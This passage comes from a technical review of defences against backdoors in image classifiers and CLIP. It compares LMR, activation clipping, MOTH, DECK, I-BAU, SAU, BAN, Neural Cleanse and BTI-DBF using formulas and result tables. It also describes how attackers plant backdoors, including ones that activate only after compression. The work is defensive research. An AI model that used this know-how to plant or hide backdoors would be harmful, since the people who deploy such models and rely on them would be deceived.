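| Selective + conditional margin | 9.83 | 64.91 |
| All three, *m*₁ = 10 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

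Larger margins generally helped, which supports the idea behind the method. But on the ResNet-18, the combination without suppression loss did better than suppression with a margin of 5. Some of LMR's effect there may come from leaving out the target class's examples and requiring a clearer lead for the other classes. The default margin of 3 would probably have been too small in this setting.

With only ten images, LMR reduced the ASR of BadNets and of LIRA, an attack with a learned, nearly invisible trigger, to about 0.5%. More data mainly improved clean accuracy, which also depended on *α*, the weight of the suppression loss. As *α* varied from 0.5 to 3, ASR stayed below 0.4%, but clean accuracy ranged from 83.7% to 94.4%.

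Recovered accuracy can remain well below clean accuracy even when ASR falls close to zero. For Blend on a VGG-16 network, LMR cut ASR from 98.84% to 0.30%, but recovered accuracy was only 70.70%, compared with a clean accuracy of 92.20%. The recovered accuracy figure apparently includes images from the target class, since recovered accuracy and ASR added up to more than 100% before the defence. If so, between 21% and 32% of triggered images from the other classes were still misclassified, but not as the attacker's target class.

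The supplement lists the same six Blend figures for a MobileNetV2 network, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. Recovered accuracy for Blend was also below clean accuracy on the vision transformer (67.58% versus 94.00%) and on Tiny-ImageNet (55.74% versus 73.56%). For the BadNets patch on VGG-16, recovered accuracy was 89.98%. Some of the gap for Blend may come from its damage to the image itself, which the results don't separate from the effect of any remaining trigger shift.

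### Backdoors that compression activates

An attacker can also plant a backdoor that stays inactive until the owner compresses the model. Two common ways to compress a model are quantisation, which rounds each weight slightly so that it can be stored in fewer bits, and pruning, which deletes the channels with the smallest weights. The attacker trains the full and compressed versions together so that the full model classifies images correctly even when they contain the trigger, but the compressed model assigns triggered images to the target class. Testing the downloaded model before compressing it would therefore not reveal the backdoor, even if the owner had the trigger.

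Yang and colleagues apply LMR before compression, reasoning that a wider gap below the competing classes leaves more room for the changes compression causes. The derivation above doesn't cover this case, because compression changes the weights as well as the features. The results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 are still strong. After 8-bit quantisation, LMR reduced ASR from 99.73% to 0.47% and clean accuracy from 91.62% to 91.15%. Against a version trained with a clean teacher model, it reduced ASR from 99.58% to 0.14%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.74% to 91.86%. EFRAP, a defence designed for quantisation, reached an ASR of 0.61% there with no loss of accuracy. It did little against ordinary backdoors, whose average ASR stayed at 89.41%.

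LMR alone lowered the unpruned ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 90.93% to 84.65%, and it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on VGG-16 and 4.4 on MobileNetV2. Pruning makes this loss harder to see, because LMR seems to improve accuracy when both models are pruned. Pruning half of the attacked ResNet-18 gave an ASR of 99.99% and a clean accuracy of 81.74%, while applying LMR before pruning gave 1.54% and 84.08%. After 60% of the repaired VGG-16 was pruned, ASR rose to 12.93%, with recovered accuracy at 61.38%.

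### Limiting margins by clipping activations

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) is earlier work that also uses margins, but it does not change the weights. It searches for the input that gives each class its largest possible margin. The search starts from random pixels and needs no clean images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually large maximum margin, and use a linear classifier to show why.

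Suppose the classifier fits every training example with a margin of at least *τ*. A clean image *x* of class *s* then satisfies (*w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>)·*x* ≥ *τ*. If the attacker adds a trigger *u* and relabels the image as the target class *t*, the classifier must also satisfy (*w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub>)·(*x* + *u*) ≥ *τ*. Adding the two gives

(*w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub>)·*u* ≥ 2*τ*.

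The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the original class and then add a margin for the target class. In the two-feature example, it contributes 4 to cancel the evidence for A and 1 more for the margin. This argument is only a guide for deep networks, because other classes may also have large maximum margins.

Wang and colleagues repair the model by capping each neuron's activation. They choose the lowest caps that preserve the logits and accuracy on clean images. In the two-feature example, capping *h*₂ at 0.5 changes the triggered input from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), which the model assigns to A. The genuine member of T at (0.5, 0.5) stays in T, whereas the model misclassified it when the weight was cut or *h*₂ was halved for every input. Capping does less damage here because the trigger produces a larger activation than any clean input.

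Clipping fails when a trigger raises activations only slightly above their clean values, as a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image does. With 20 clean images per class, clipping reduced the BadNets attack success rate from 99.9% to 1.8%, but left the chessboard attack's at 99.5%.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, therefore chose the limits by their effect on margins. Their objective, MMAC, is

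(change in the clean logits)² + *λ* × (largest margin that any input can produce, averaged over all classes).

The method alternates between searching for inputs with large margins and adjusting the limits to reduce those margins. It treats every class as a possible target, so it doesn't have to identify the real one. An extension called MMDF also keeps the original model and compares it with the clipped model on each new input. If clipping reduces an input's margin much more than usual, MMDF rejects the original answer and takes the clipped model's best alternative. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, in percent.

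| Defence | BadNets: ASR | BadNets: recovered accuracy | Chessboard: ASR | Chessboard: recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy of a model with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41 | 0.57 | 99.26 | 0.59 | 91.41 |
| Original clipping | 1.49 | 86.53 | 81.77 | 14.19 | 88.70 |
| MMAC | 2.21 | 83.57 | 26.19 | 52.12 | 87.47 |
| MMDF | 0.09 | 86.01 | 0.45 | 67.35 | 88.99 |

MMAC's chessboard result varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 36 points in ASR. MMDF's ASR is very low partly because it forbids the original answer whenever it flags an input. Its recovered accuracy of 67.35% is a better indication of how often it helps. Both methods also reduce the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor.

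### When the target class is hard to find

LMR depends on identifying the target class correctly. If it picked the wrong class, Phase 1 would push back that class and keep training on the real target's examples. The suppression loss would even allow the real target's logit to rise, since the real target would count as one of the competing classes.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives two reasons why searches for a target class can fail. An ordinary class may be so distinctive that it produces an extreme score without any backdoor. A weak trigger, or one that the model learned from few examples, may add too little to the target class's score for that class to stand out.

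To address this, they reduce the contribution of each class's ordinary features. They use ten clean images per class to learn which features in the last convolutional layer the model needs to recognise that class. They then repeat the maximum-margin search with a penalty on inputs whose features point in the same direction as those of the clean images. This should leave little for an ordinary class but preserve the trigger's contribution for the target class.

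The tests used the lowest poisoning rates that still produced effective attacks. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 trials in which the backdoor was detected and the correct class identified. In a one-to-one attack, the trigger works on images of only one class.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Maximum margin | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1% | 82 | 92 |
| Clean-label | 5% | 30 | 76 |
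| Clean-label | 10% | 78 | 100 |
| BPP | 1% | 0 | 36 |
| BPP | 10% | 66 | 88 |
| BadNets, one-to-one | 0.1% | 66 | 96 |
| WaNet, one-to-one | 5% | 0 | 20 |

The penalty helped in every row, but it didn't make the search reliable against subtle attacks. Adding correctly labelled triggered images, as Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks do, reduced the search's success on one-to-one BadNets to 40% without the penalty and 70% with it.

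Yang, Miller and Kesidis's results make LMR's perfect record less reassuring, because that record comes mainly from attacks at 10% poisoning. They didn't test LMR's unlearning step, though, so their results don't contradict the record. Li and colleagues also warn that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from clean ones at poisoning rates of 1% or less. In their tests at 1% poisoning, RNP reduced a BadNets model's clean accuracy from 92.67% to 84.80%. A defender should therefore treat the class that unlearning finds as a good guess, especially if the attack may have used few images.

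### What if there are several target classes?

Several triggers for the same class need not be a problem. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested models with ten triggers and one target, and the maximum-margin search found the target in 90% of trials, or 98% with the penalty. Problems arise when different inputs go to different targets, as in an all-to-all attack, where the trigger sends each class to the next one.

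LMR identifies only one target class, so backdoors with other targets would remain. A defender could apply the suppression loss to several classes, but with diminishing returns. If every class is suspected, selective cross-entropy has no examples left to train on. The suppression loss then requires only that each clean image's correct class lead every other class by 3, much like methods that widen the distance between all pairs of classes. A confident backdoored model already meets that requirement on most clean images.

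Wang and colleagues point out that searching for an outlier fails for a similar reason, because no ordinary classes remain for comparison when every class is a target. Their clipping method doesn't need that comparison. It reduced average ASR to 1.7% on ten all-to-all models while keeping clean accuracy at 89.3%. RNP also starts by unlearning, but its pruning doesn't need a single target class. It cut ASR from 92.18% to 1.24% on all-to-all BadNets and from 84.23% to 11.56% on all-to-all Blend. A defender who can't assume a single target therefore has more reason to try clipping or RNP than LMR.

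## Does widening the distance between classes remove backdoors?

A defender who can't identify the target class can try to push all the classes apart. This assumes that a backdoor is an unusually short path between classes, because a small pattern is enough to move an image from its own class into the attacker's. If training lengthens the shortest paths between classes, it should also lengthen the backdoor's path, until the trigger is too small to move an image into the target class. The defender searches for small changes that mislead the model and trains it to give the correct answer despite them. This works well when those changes resemble the trigger but is much less reliable otherwise.

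### Class distance and MOTH

Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Model Orthogonalization*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, defined the distance from class *a* to class *b* as

‖*a* → *b*‖ = min<sub>T</sub> E‖*T*(*x*) − *x*‖,

where *T* is a change that makes the model assign images *x* of class *a* to class *b*, and E is the average over those images. The distance from *b* to *a* can be different.

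They estimate it by trigger inversion, which means searching for a trigger that would have this effect. With a mask *m* and a pattern *t*, the search minimises

*L*(*f*((1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *t*), *b*) + *λ*‖*m*‖₁.

The first term is the classification loss for class *b*, and the second is the sum of the mask's entries. The estimated distance is therefore roughly the number of pixel values that the smallest pattern replaces. The pattern only has to move 90% of a sample of 100 images to class *b*.

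The MOTH method picks a pair of classes and searches for the patterns in both directions at once. It stamps each pattern on images of the class it came from, then trains the model on those images with their correct labels.

A flat boundary shows why both directions matter. Suppose the two classes have their centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Let *θ* be the angle between the line joining the centres and the perpendicular to the boundary, and let *s* be how far the boundary has shifted towards the second class. The distances from the two centres to the boundary are

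cos *θ* + *s* and cos *θ* − *s*.

Training against patterns in one direction can succeed just by increasing *s*, which shortens the other distance by the same amount. When training later switches direction, the boundary moves back. Turning the boundary until *θ* = 0 lengthens both distances and makes the boundary perpendicular to the line between the centres, which is the "orthogonalization" in the paper's title.

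Tao and colleagues saw this oscillation on CIFAR-10 when they trained one direction at a time. Between iterations 250 and 400, the distance from aeroplane to deer fell while the distance from deer to aeroplane kept growing. Training one direction at a time raised the average distance by 78.90%, compared with 108.62% for training both together.

Ten classes form 45 pairs, but the 43 classes of GTSRB form 903, and some pairs have little room to grow. The distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 iterations, while deer and horse hardly moved apart. MOTH therefore uses a scheduler to choose pairs:

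- In a warm-up phase, it searches for one pattern per class that sends all the other classes there. A large fall in the loss for a source class suggests that the pair is far apart and has room to grow.
- As training goes on, the scheduler relies more on how much each pair's distance has grown in recent rounds.
- In 30% of rounds it picks a pair at random, so that a slow start doesn't exclude a pair for good.

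On GTSRB, MOTH took 74 minutes, compared with 1,684 minutes for a version that treated all pairs equally. The slower version increased the average distance by 202%, compared with 112% for MOTH.

Tao and colleagues report that MOTH increased class distance by an average of 177.63% across all their tests (the paper's conclusion gives 149.9%), with less than one point of accuracy lost. This measure favours MOTH because the same kind of search produces the training patterns and measures the result. However, ABS, a different trigger search, also found a large increase on the one model where they tried it.

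The removal results are more relevant to a defender. Tao and colleagues tested removal on 59 poisoned models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. The trigger was a polygon on a traffic sign, and it worked on only one class. Using 5% of the training data, MOTH cut ASR from almost 100% to about 1% on average, while the best of three other methods left it at 26.75%. Neural Cleanse removed only 7 of the 59 backdoors. They attribute this to it searching only once for the smallest trigger, which may not be the one the attacker planted.

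### Small triggers in clean models

A short distance between two classes is weak evidence of an attack, because clean models can have one too. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier that nobody had poisoned, Tao and colleagues found a pattern equivalent to about 14 × 14 pixels, on 224 × 224 images, that made the model classify over 90% of turtles as birds. They call such patterns "natural backdoors", and found them to be about as small as the patterns their search recovered from poisoned models.

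These patterns also make it less clear what "removing a backdoor" should mean. It could mean that the attacker's trigger stops working, which ASR measures, or that no small pattern moves images between classes, which class distance measures. Many clean models would fail the second, stricter test. MOTH is designed to meet that test, and disabling the attacker's trigger is a side effect.

Some pairs of classes can't pass that test. Two traffic signs in one clean TrojAI model differed only by an arrow. MOTH raised their distance from 1,842 to 3,964, still smaller than a planted trigger of size 4,215. Pushing them much further apart would require the model to ignore the arrow, their only difference. A sensible goal would be a distance that matches the real difference between the classes, but there is no independent measure of that difference.

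Tao and colleagues suggest that developers publish a model's class distances after hardening it, so that later poisoning would show up as an unusually short distance. They have some evidence that this could help. The leading TrojAI detector had wrongly flagged 32 clean models, but it flagged only six of them after MOTH hardened them.

### DECK and triggers that cover the whole image

MOTH trains against static patterns, which put the same pixels on every image. It did less well against triggers that vary with the image. ASR averaged 9% for triggers that imitate reflections, but stayed between 17.6% and 44.5% for composite triggers, which mix features of ordinary objects. For photo-filter triggers, ASR fell below 3.1% in 23 of 28 models. When Tao and colleagues replaced the mask with a change to the mean and spread of the pixel values, ASR fell to nearly zero in 27 of the 28 models and to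 about 10% in the other.

The same group developed this idea further. As Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DECK*, point out, counting changed pixels is useless when a trigger changes all of them. DECK uses a pre-trained encoder to turn an image into features, alters the features with an extra layer, and uses a decoder to turn them back into an image. The extra layer applies different filters to different regions, because a photo filter may darken the edges and brighten the middle. DECK trains this layer to minimise

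*L*<sub>CE</sub> + *α*(*λ*₀*L*<sub>content</sub> + *λ*₁*L*<sub>SSIM</sub> + *λ*₂*L*<sub>smooth</sub> + *L*<sub>norm</sub>).

The first term is the classification loss for the altered image's target class. The others limit changes to the image's features and visible structure, keep neighbouring pixels similar, and keep overall colour statistics close to those of ordinary images. Class distance is now the mean squared difference between the encoder's features for the altered and original images. DECK then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels, choosing pairs much as MOTH does.

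Tao and colleagues tested DECK on 50 models with six kinds of whole-image trigger, and average ASR fell from 99.06% to 1.94%. On the 34 models with photo-filter triggers, DECK left an average ASR of 0.55%. On the other 16, ASR fell from 97.16% to 4.90%, and clean accuracy from 86.42% to 84.59%. MOTH left an ASR of 31.68% on the same 16 models. DECK doesn't cover patch triggers, for which its designers recommend MOTH.

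The two papers also show that class distance depends heavily on how it is measured. For a clean ResNet-32 that reads house numbers, MOTH raised the average distance by 190% when it was measured with patches, but lowered it by 24% when it was measured with DECK's whole-image changes. Training can thus make a model harder to fool with a patch but easier to fool with a change of colour, so a large increase in class distance is reassuring only for the kind of trigger used to measure it.

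### Training against the worst change

MOTH and DECK search for changes between particular pairs of classes. Three related methods search for whatever change raises the model's loss most, so they need neither pairs nor a target class. They share the form

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>δ∈S</sub> *L*(*θ*, *δ*),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *δ* is the change and *S* is the set of allowed changes. The inner search takes the place of the missing trigger, and the outer step trains the model to withstand what the search finds. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, with a separate small change for each image.

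**One change for all images.** I-BAU, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, uses the same change for every image, as a fixed trigger would. It solves

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>‖δ‖≤C</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> + *δ*), *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where *C* limits the size of the change. The search raises the loss for the correct label, so it doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose.

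The obvious procedure is to find *δ*, hold it fixed, update the model, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues found this very unstable, with ASR varying widely between runs. One reason is that the best *δ* changes when the weights change. If *H* is the averaged loss above, its full gradient with respect to the weights is

∇<sub>θ</sub>*H* + (d*δ*/d*θ*)<sup>T</sup>∇<sub>δ</sub>*H*.

At an exact maximum inside the allowed set, ∇<sub>δ</sub>*H* is zero and the second term disappears. A real search stops before reaching it, so the term remains, and I-BAU estimates it from second derivatives. This estimate is a useful approximation, because the formula for d*δ*/d*θ* is exact only at such a maximum.

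Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU against seven triggers on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training data poisoned and 5,000 clean images available to the defence. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.6% to 10.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.3%. On an all-to-all attack, I-BAU cut ASR from 85.02% to 10.46%, but clean accuracy fell by six percentage points.

**Mistakes that both models share.** In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei and colleagues let the change *ε* differ for each image, which suits triggers that vary with the image. If the trigger's effect on the pixels lies within the allowed set *S*, the error rate under the worst changes in *S* is an upper limit on ASR, because a model that withstands every change in *S* also withstands the trigger. But this limit is loose, because most harmful changes have nothing to do with the backdoor, and training against all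 of them lowers accuracy.

Wei and colleagues tighten the limit by comparing the repaired model with the original. Suppose a triggered image fooled the original model. If it still fools the repaired one, both models must assign it to the same wrong class. Only changes that lead both models to the same mistake matter for that image. Their method, SAU, searches for such changes by maximising

(*λ*₃/2)[CE(*p*<sub>θ</sub>, *y*) + CE(*p*<sub>orig</sub>, *y*)] − *λ*₄ JS(*p*<sub>θ</sub>, *p*<sub>orig</sub>).

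Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> and *p*<sub>orig</sub> are the class probabilities that the repaired and original models give to the changed image, CE is cross-entropy, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The first part rewards mistakes and the second rewards agreement. The outer step then minimises

*λ*₁ CE(*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*) − *λ*₂ log(1 − *p*<sub>θ,ỹ</sub>(*x* + *ε*)),

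where *ỹ* is the original model's answer for the changed image. The second term applies only when *ỹ* is wrong, and it lowers the repaired model's probability for that answer. It doesn't raise the probability of the correct class in particular, so a triggered image may end up in a third class.

Wei and colleagues compared SAU with I-BAU at 10% poisoning, using a 5% defence set. Each cell gives ASR and then recovered accuracy, both measured after the defence and in percent. The low-frequency attack adds a smooth, faint pattern to the image.

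| Attack | CIFAR-10, I-BAU | CIFAR-10, SAU | Tiny-ImageNet, I-BAU | Tiny-ImageNet, SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.2 / 88.9 | 1.5 / 88.8 | 98.3 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 51.2 |
| Blend | 14.0 / 53.2 | 6.1 / 64.9 | 93.0 / 4.2 | 0.1 / 25.3 |
| Input-aware | 63.4 / 32.7 | 1.3 / 88.5 | 56.1 / 24.9 | 0.3 / 42.3 |
| Low-frequency | 21.8 / 64.4 | 4.2 / 81.5 | 88.0 / 6.8 | 1.0 / 35.9 |

I-BAU's weakness against the input-aware attack makes sense, because a single change can't match a trigger that differs for every image. Its failure against the BadNets patch on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to explain but might come from its settings. SAU's result for Blend on Tiny-ImageNet shows the gap in its objective. After the repair, the attack almost never succeeded, but the model classified only a quarter of the triggered images correctly, compared with about half of the clean ones. As in the LMR tests, damage to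 the image may explain some of this difference in accuracy.

SAU also failed against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet. Wei and colleagues capped the change to any pixel value at 0.2. The WaNet warp changed the most affected value by 0.172 on average on CIFAR-10, where SAU worked, and by 0.348 on Tiny-ImageNet. This is consistent with the theory, which covers only triggers within the cap. Staying within it seems to help, but it can't be a strict requirement, because SAU easily removed a BadNets backdoor whose white patch changes pixels on a dark background by far more than 0.2.

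**Changes to the neurons.** Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, leave the images alone and change the weights. BAN multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + *δ* and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + *ξ*. It searches within a fixed limit for the values that solve

max<sub>δ,ξ</sub> *L*(*f*(*x*; (1 + *δ*) ⊙ *w*, (1 + *ξ*) ⊙ *b*), *y*)

on clean images. In a clean model, the resulting errors spread over many classes. In a backdoored model, more and more images from every class go to the target class as the noise grows, which suggests that the noise activates the backdoor without any trigger. BAN then fine-tunes the model to minimise

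*L*(*f*(*x*; *w*, *b*), *y*) + *λ*₂ *L*(*f*(*x*; (1 + *δ*) ⊙ *w*, (1 + *ξ*) ⊙ *b*), *y*).

The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second trains the model to classify images correctly while the noise is present.

BAN's search resembles FT-SAM's, which also looks for harmful changes to the weights, but BAN's separate noise on the bias could activate neurons that clean images leave inactive. Suppose a neuron's weighted input is 4 and its bias is −5. The total is −1, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. Raising the weights by 30% and shrinking the bias by 30% gives 5.2 − 3.5 = 1.7, and the neuron becomes active. Clean images can then produce a gradient for the weights that depend on it. But the search gets no gradient from an inactive neuron, so its random starting point may have to activate the neuron first.

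BAN's main published advantage is in detection. Xu and colleagues combined weight noise with a mask that separates ordinary features from suspected backdoor features, and detected backdoored models 9.99% more often on average than BTI-DBF, an earlier detector. This supports the idea that weight noise can expose a backdoor, but a method that detects backdoors well may not remove them well.

### What the training costs

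Searching over pairs of classes is slow. On five clean models for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, MOTH took 66 minutes on average, longer than the 46 minutes needed to train the models. DECK took 22 minutes but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 for MOTH. I-BAU is much faster because it doesn't go through the classes one by one. It needed about seven seconds to bring the ASR of single-target attacks below 20%, whereas Neural Cleanse needed more than six minutes on CIFAR-10 and half an hour on GTSRB. But an ASR of 20% is a lenient standard, and harder attacks took I-BAU more rounds.

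Training against a broader set of changes usually lowers accuracy more. In the DECK tests, a ResNet-20 trained with ordinary adversarial training reached 74.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.52% for a normally trained one. SAU avoids part of this loss by focusing on shared mistakes. On a Tiny-ImageNet model with a Blend backdoor, it reached a clean accuracy of 51.47% and an ASR of 0.02%, compared with 46.39% and 38.03% for ordinary adversarial training. SAU still lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points on the four Tiny-ImageNet models in the table.

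A very small defence set makes the loss of clean accuracy worse. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still cut the attack success rate of a watermark trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

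## How is a recovered trigger reassigned to the correct class?

MOTH, I-BAU and SAU train a model against changes that substitute for the unknown trigger. A more direct repair reconstructs the trigger. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on both versions. If the reconstruction moves images to the same part of feature space as the real trigger, this training reassigns that region to the correct classes.

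### What the triggered images add

Let *x̂*<sub>i</sub> be the clean image *x*<sub>i</sub> with the reconstructed trigger added. The repair minimises

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [CE(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>) + *λ* CE(*f*(*x̂*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>)],

where CE is cross-entropy, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct class and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second produces a large error exactly where the backdoor acts, which clean images can't do.

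In the two-feature example, training on the clean input never changes the weight of 5 that makes the trigger work. The model assigns the triggered input (1, 1) to the target class T with 73% probability, so training on it with the label A gives a gradient of (0.73, 0.73) for T's weights. The attack then fails after about 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with about 4,700 steps on the clean input.

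The clean images are still necessary. The genuine member of T at (0.5, 0.5) has feature values half as large as those of the triggered input. In a head without constants, halving the features halves every logit, so the two inputs receive the same class. To classify both correctly, training has to add constants or change the earlier layers, and only the loss on genuine members of T drives that change.

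### Neural Cleanse

The defender first has to find the trigger and its target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats each class in turn as the possible target and searches for a mask and a pattern that make the model assign clean images to that class. Its objective, which MOTH later adopted, penalizes large masks. The mask's entries can take any value from 0 to 1, so the search can follow gradients. The method adjusts the weight of the penalty during the search so that the model still assigns more than 99% of images with the pattern to the target class.

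The size penalty stops the search from covering the whole image with a picture of the candidate class, which would work for every class. The pattern found for the real target should then be no larger than the attacker's trigger, since that trigger already makes the model predict the target class. Other classes usually need a larger pattern, so pattern size helps identify the target.

An outlier test then compares the sizes. If *s* is the size of one class's pattern, its anomaly index is

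|*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose five classes have patterns of size 15, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90 and the MAD is 10, so the first class has an index of about 5.1. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

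In tests on six backdoored models, the index was always above 3, while it stayed below 2 for the matching clean models. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face-recognition model. Wang and colleagues found that repairing falsely flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The repair trained each model for one pass on 10% of its training data (all of it for PubFig, a small set of faces), with the reconstructed trigger added to a fifth of these images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent after this repair and after two alternatives. The last two models contain backdoors from the TrojanNN attack.

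| Model | No defence | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
| YouTube faces | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| PubFig faces | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Trojan square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Trojan watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first four rows are strong evidence that the second loss term helps, because clean images alone barely weakened those backdoors. Using the reconstructed trigger lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points, on traffic signs. Wang and colleagues didn't measure recovered accuracy, although this loss trains for it directly.

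### Triggers that are not small or fixed

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and identical on every image. Trigger size mainly affects the outlier test. On 32 × 32 traffic signs, when the trigger was a white square larger than 14 × 14, the pattern recovered for the target class was about as large as those for ordinary classes, so the test did not flag that class. The test also failed when more than eight of the 43 classes were targets, although the search still recovered the triggers. In a model where all 43 classes were targets, repairing every class without using the test cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

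If a class has several triggers, the search has to be repeated. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one class, each a white square in a different position, and one search found only one of them. Three rounds of searching and training brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

Triggers that vary with the image are a more serious problem, because no single mask and pattern can reproduce them. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how often Neural Cleanse identified the target class on CIFAR-10. It succeeded in every trial for BadNets and Blend, but in only 16% to 18% of trials for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP. Guessing would succeed in 10% of trials.

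Even a fixed trigger can be hard to reconstruct if it covers the whole image faintly. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a penalty on the mask's size favours extreme changes to a few pixels. The paper studies CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. An owner can adapt CLIP by training only a small network that adjusts the descriptions to each image, and an attacker who controls this training can plant a backdoor in that network. The trigger then hardly moves the image's features, but it changes the text features, which act like the weights of a classification head, and so moves the decision boundary for that image.

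Their search drops the size penalty and changes each pixel value by at most 4/255. For each class, it looks for one faint pattern that maximises the average margin on 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the candidate classes. The method correctly classified 47 of 50 models as backdoored or clean. Training on images that carry the reconstructed pattern but keep their correct labels then reduced ASR to below 10% in a few steps, while clean accuracy changed by at most one point. The repair is essentially the same as in Neural Cleanse, but the search is suited to a different kind of trigger.

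### Searching in feature space

BTI-DBF, a method by Xu, Huang and colleagues, recovers a trigger without assuming any particular pattern of pixels. It first identifies the features that clean classification needs, then looks for an image change that affects the other features. Because it doesn't search class by class, it is faster and can handle all-to-all attacks.

Let *φ*(*x*) be the features from the last convolutional layer, and let *g* be the part of the model that turns them into class scores. The first step finds a mask *m*, with entries between 0 and 1, that minimises

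Σ [CE(*g*(*φ*(*x*) ⊙ *m*), *y*) − CE(*g*(*φ*(*x*) ⊙ (1 − *m*)), *y*)].

The features that the mask keeps should classify clean images correctly, and the remaining ones should fail. The second step trains a network *G* that alters images. It minimises

Σ [‖(*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*G*(*x*))) ⊙ *m*‖ − ‖(*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*G*(*x*))) ⊙ (1 − *m*)‖],

subject to a limit on how far *G*(*x*) can be from *x*. The altered image should keep the features needed for clean classification but change the rest as much as possible. Because *G* sees the image, it can produce a different trigger for each one.

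The repair trains the model on both *x* and *G*(*x*) with the correct label. A third loss term, ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*G*(*x*))‖, pulls their features together. The defender then repeats all the steps on the partly repaired model, for five rounds in total.

In tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues with 5% clean data, this left ASR below 8% for six attacks on CIFAR-10. It also reduced the ASR of Qi and colleagues' adaptive Blend attack from 81.46% to 1.85%. That is reassuring, because Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies to some extent on clean and backdoor features being separate.

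A later test was less favourable to BTI-DBF. Xu, Liu and colleagues, who developed the weight-noise method BAN, trained 20 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each attack and counted how many each detector flagged. The table shows these counts and compares the ASR remaining after BTI-DBF's repair in its original paper and in this test.

| Attack | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by BTI-DBF | Flagged by BTI-DBF with a mask penalty | ASR after repair, original test (%) | ASR after repair, later test (%) |
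|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20 | 5 | 18 | 1.4 | 13.1 |
| Blend | 20 | 0 | 20 | 7.9 | 100 |
| WaNet | 11 | 7 | 18 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 19 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| BPP | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

Xu, Liu and colleagues trace the failures on BadNets and Blend to the mask. Nothing in the first step limits the mask's size, so it can keep nearly every feature. It can then meet its objective without finding the backdoor, because the kept features classify clean images well and the remaining ones are nearly all zero and carry almost no information. For BadNets, the mask's entries added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.17, close to the 2.30 that comes from guessing among ten classes. For BPP, the loss was 2.78, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the remaining features did point to a wrong class.

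Penalising the size of the mask greatly improved detection, but it doesn't seem to have isolated the BadNets backdoor either. With the penalty, the loss on clean images was 0.21 for the kept features and 0.26 for the remaining ones. Both groups could classify clean images well, so the remaining features can't all have been backdoor features.

These results weaken the assumption behind BTI-DBF. A backdoor has to be prominent in feature space for the mask to separate it from ordinary features, and a patch that is obvious in the image may not be prominent there. Prominence also seems to depend on the poisoning rate. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' BadNets models, the loss on the remaining features rose from 0.35 at 5% poisoning to 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. Different poisoning rates might explain part of the disagreement between the two papers.

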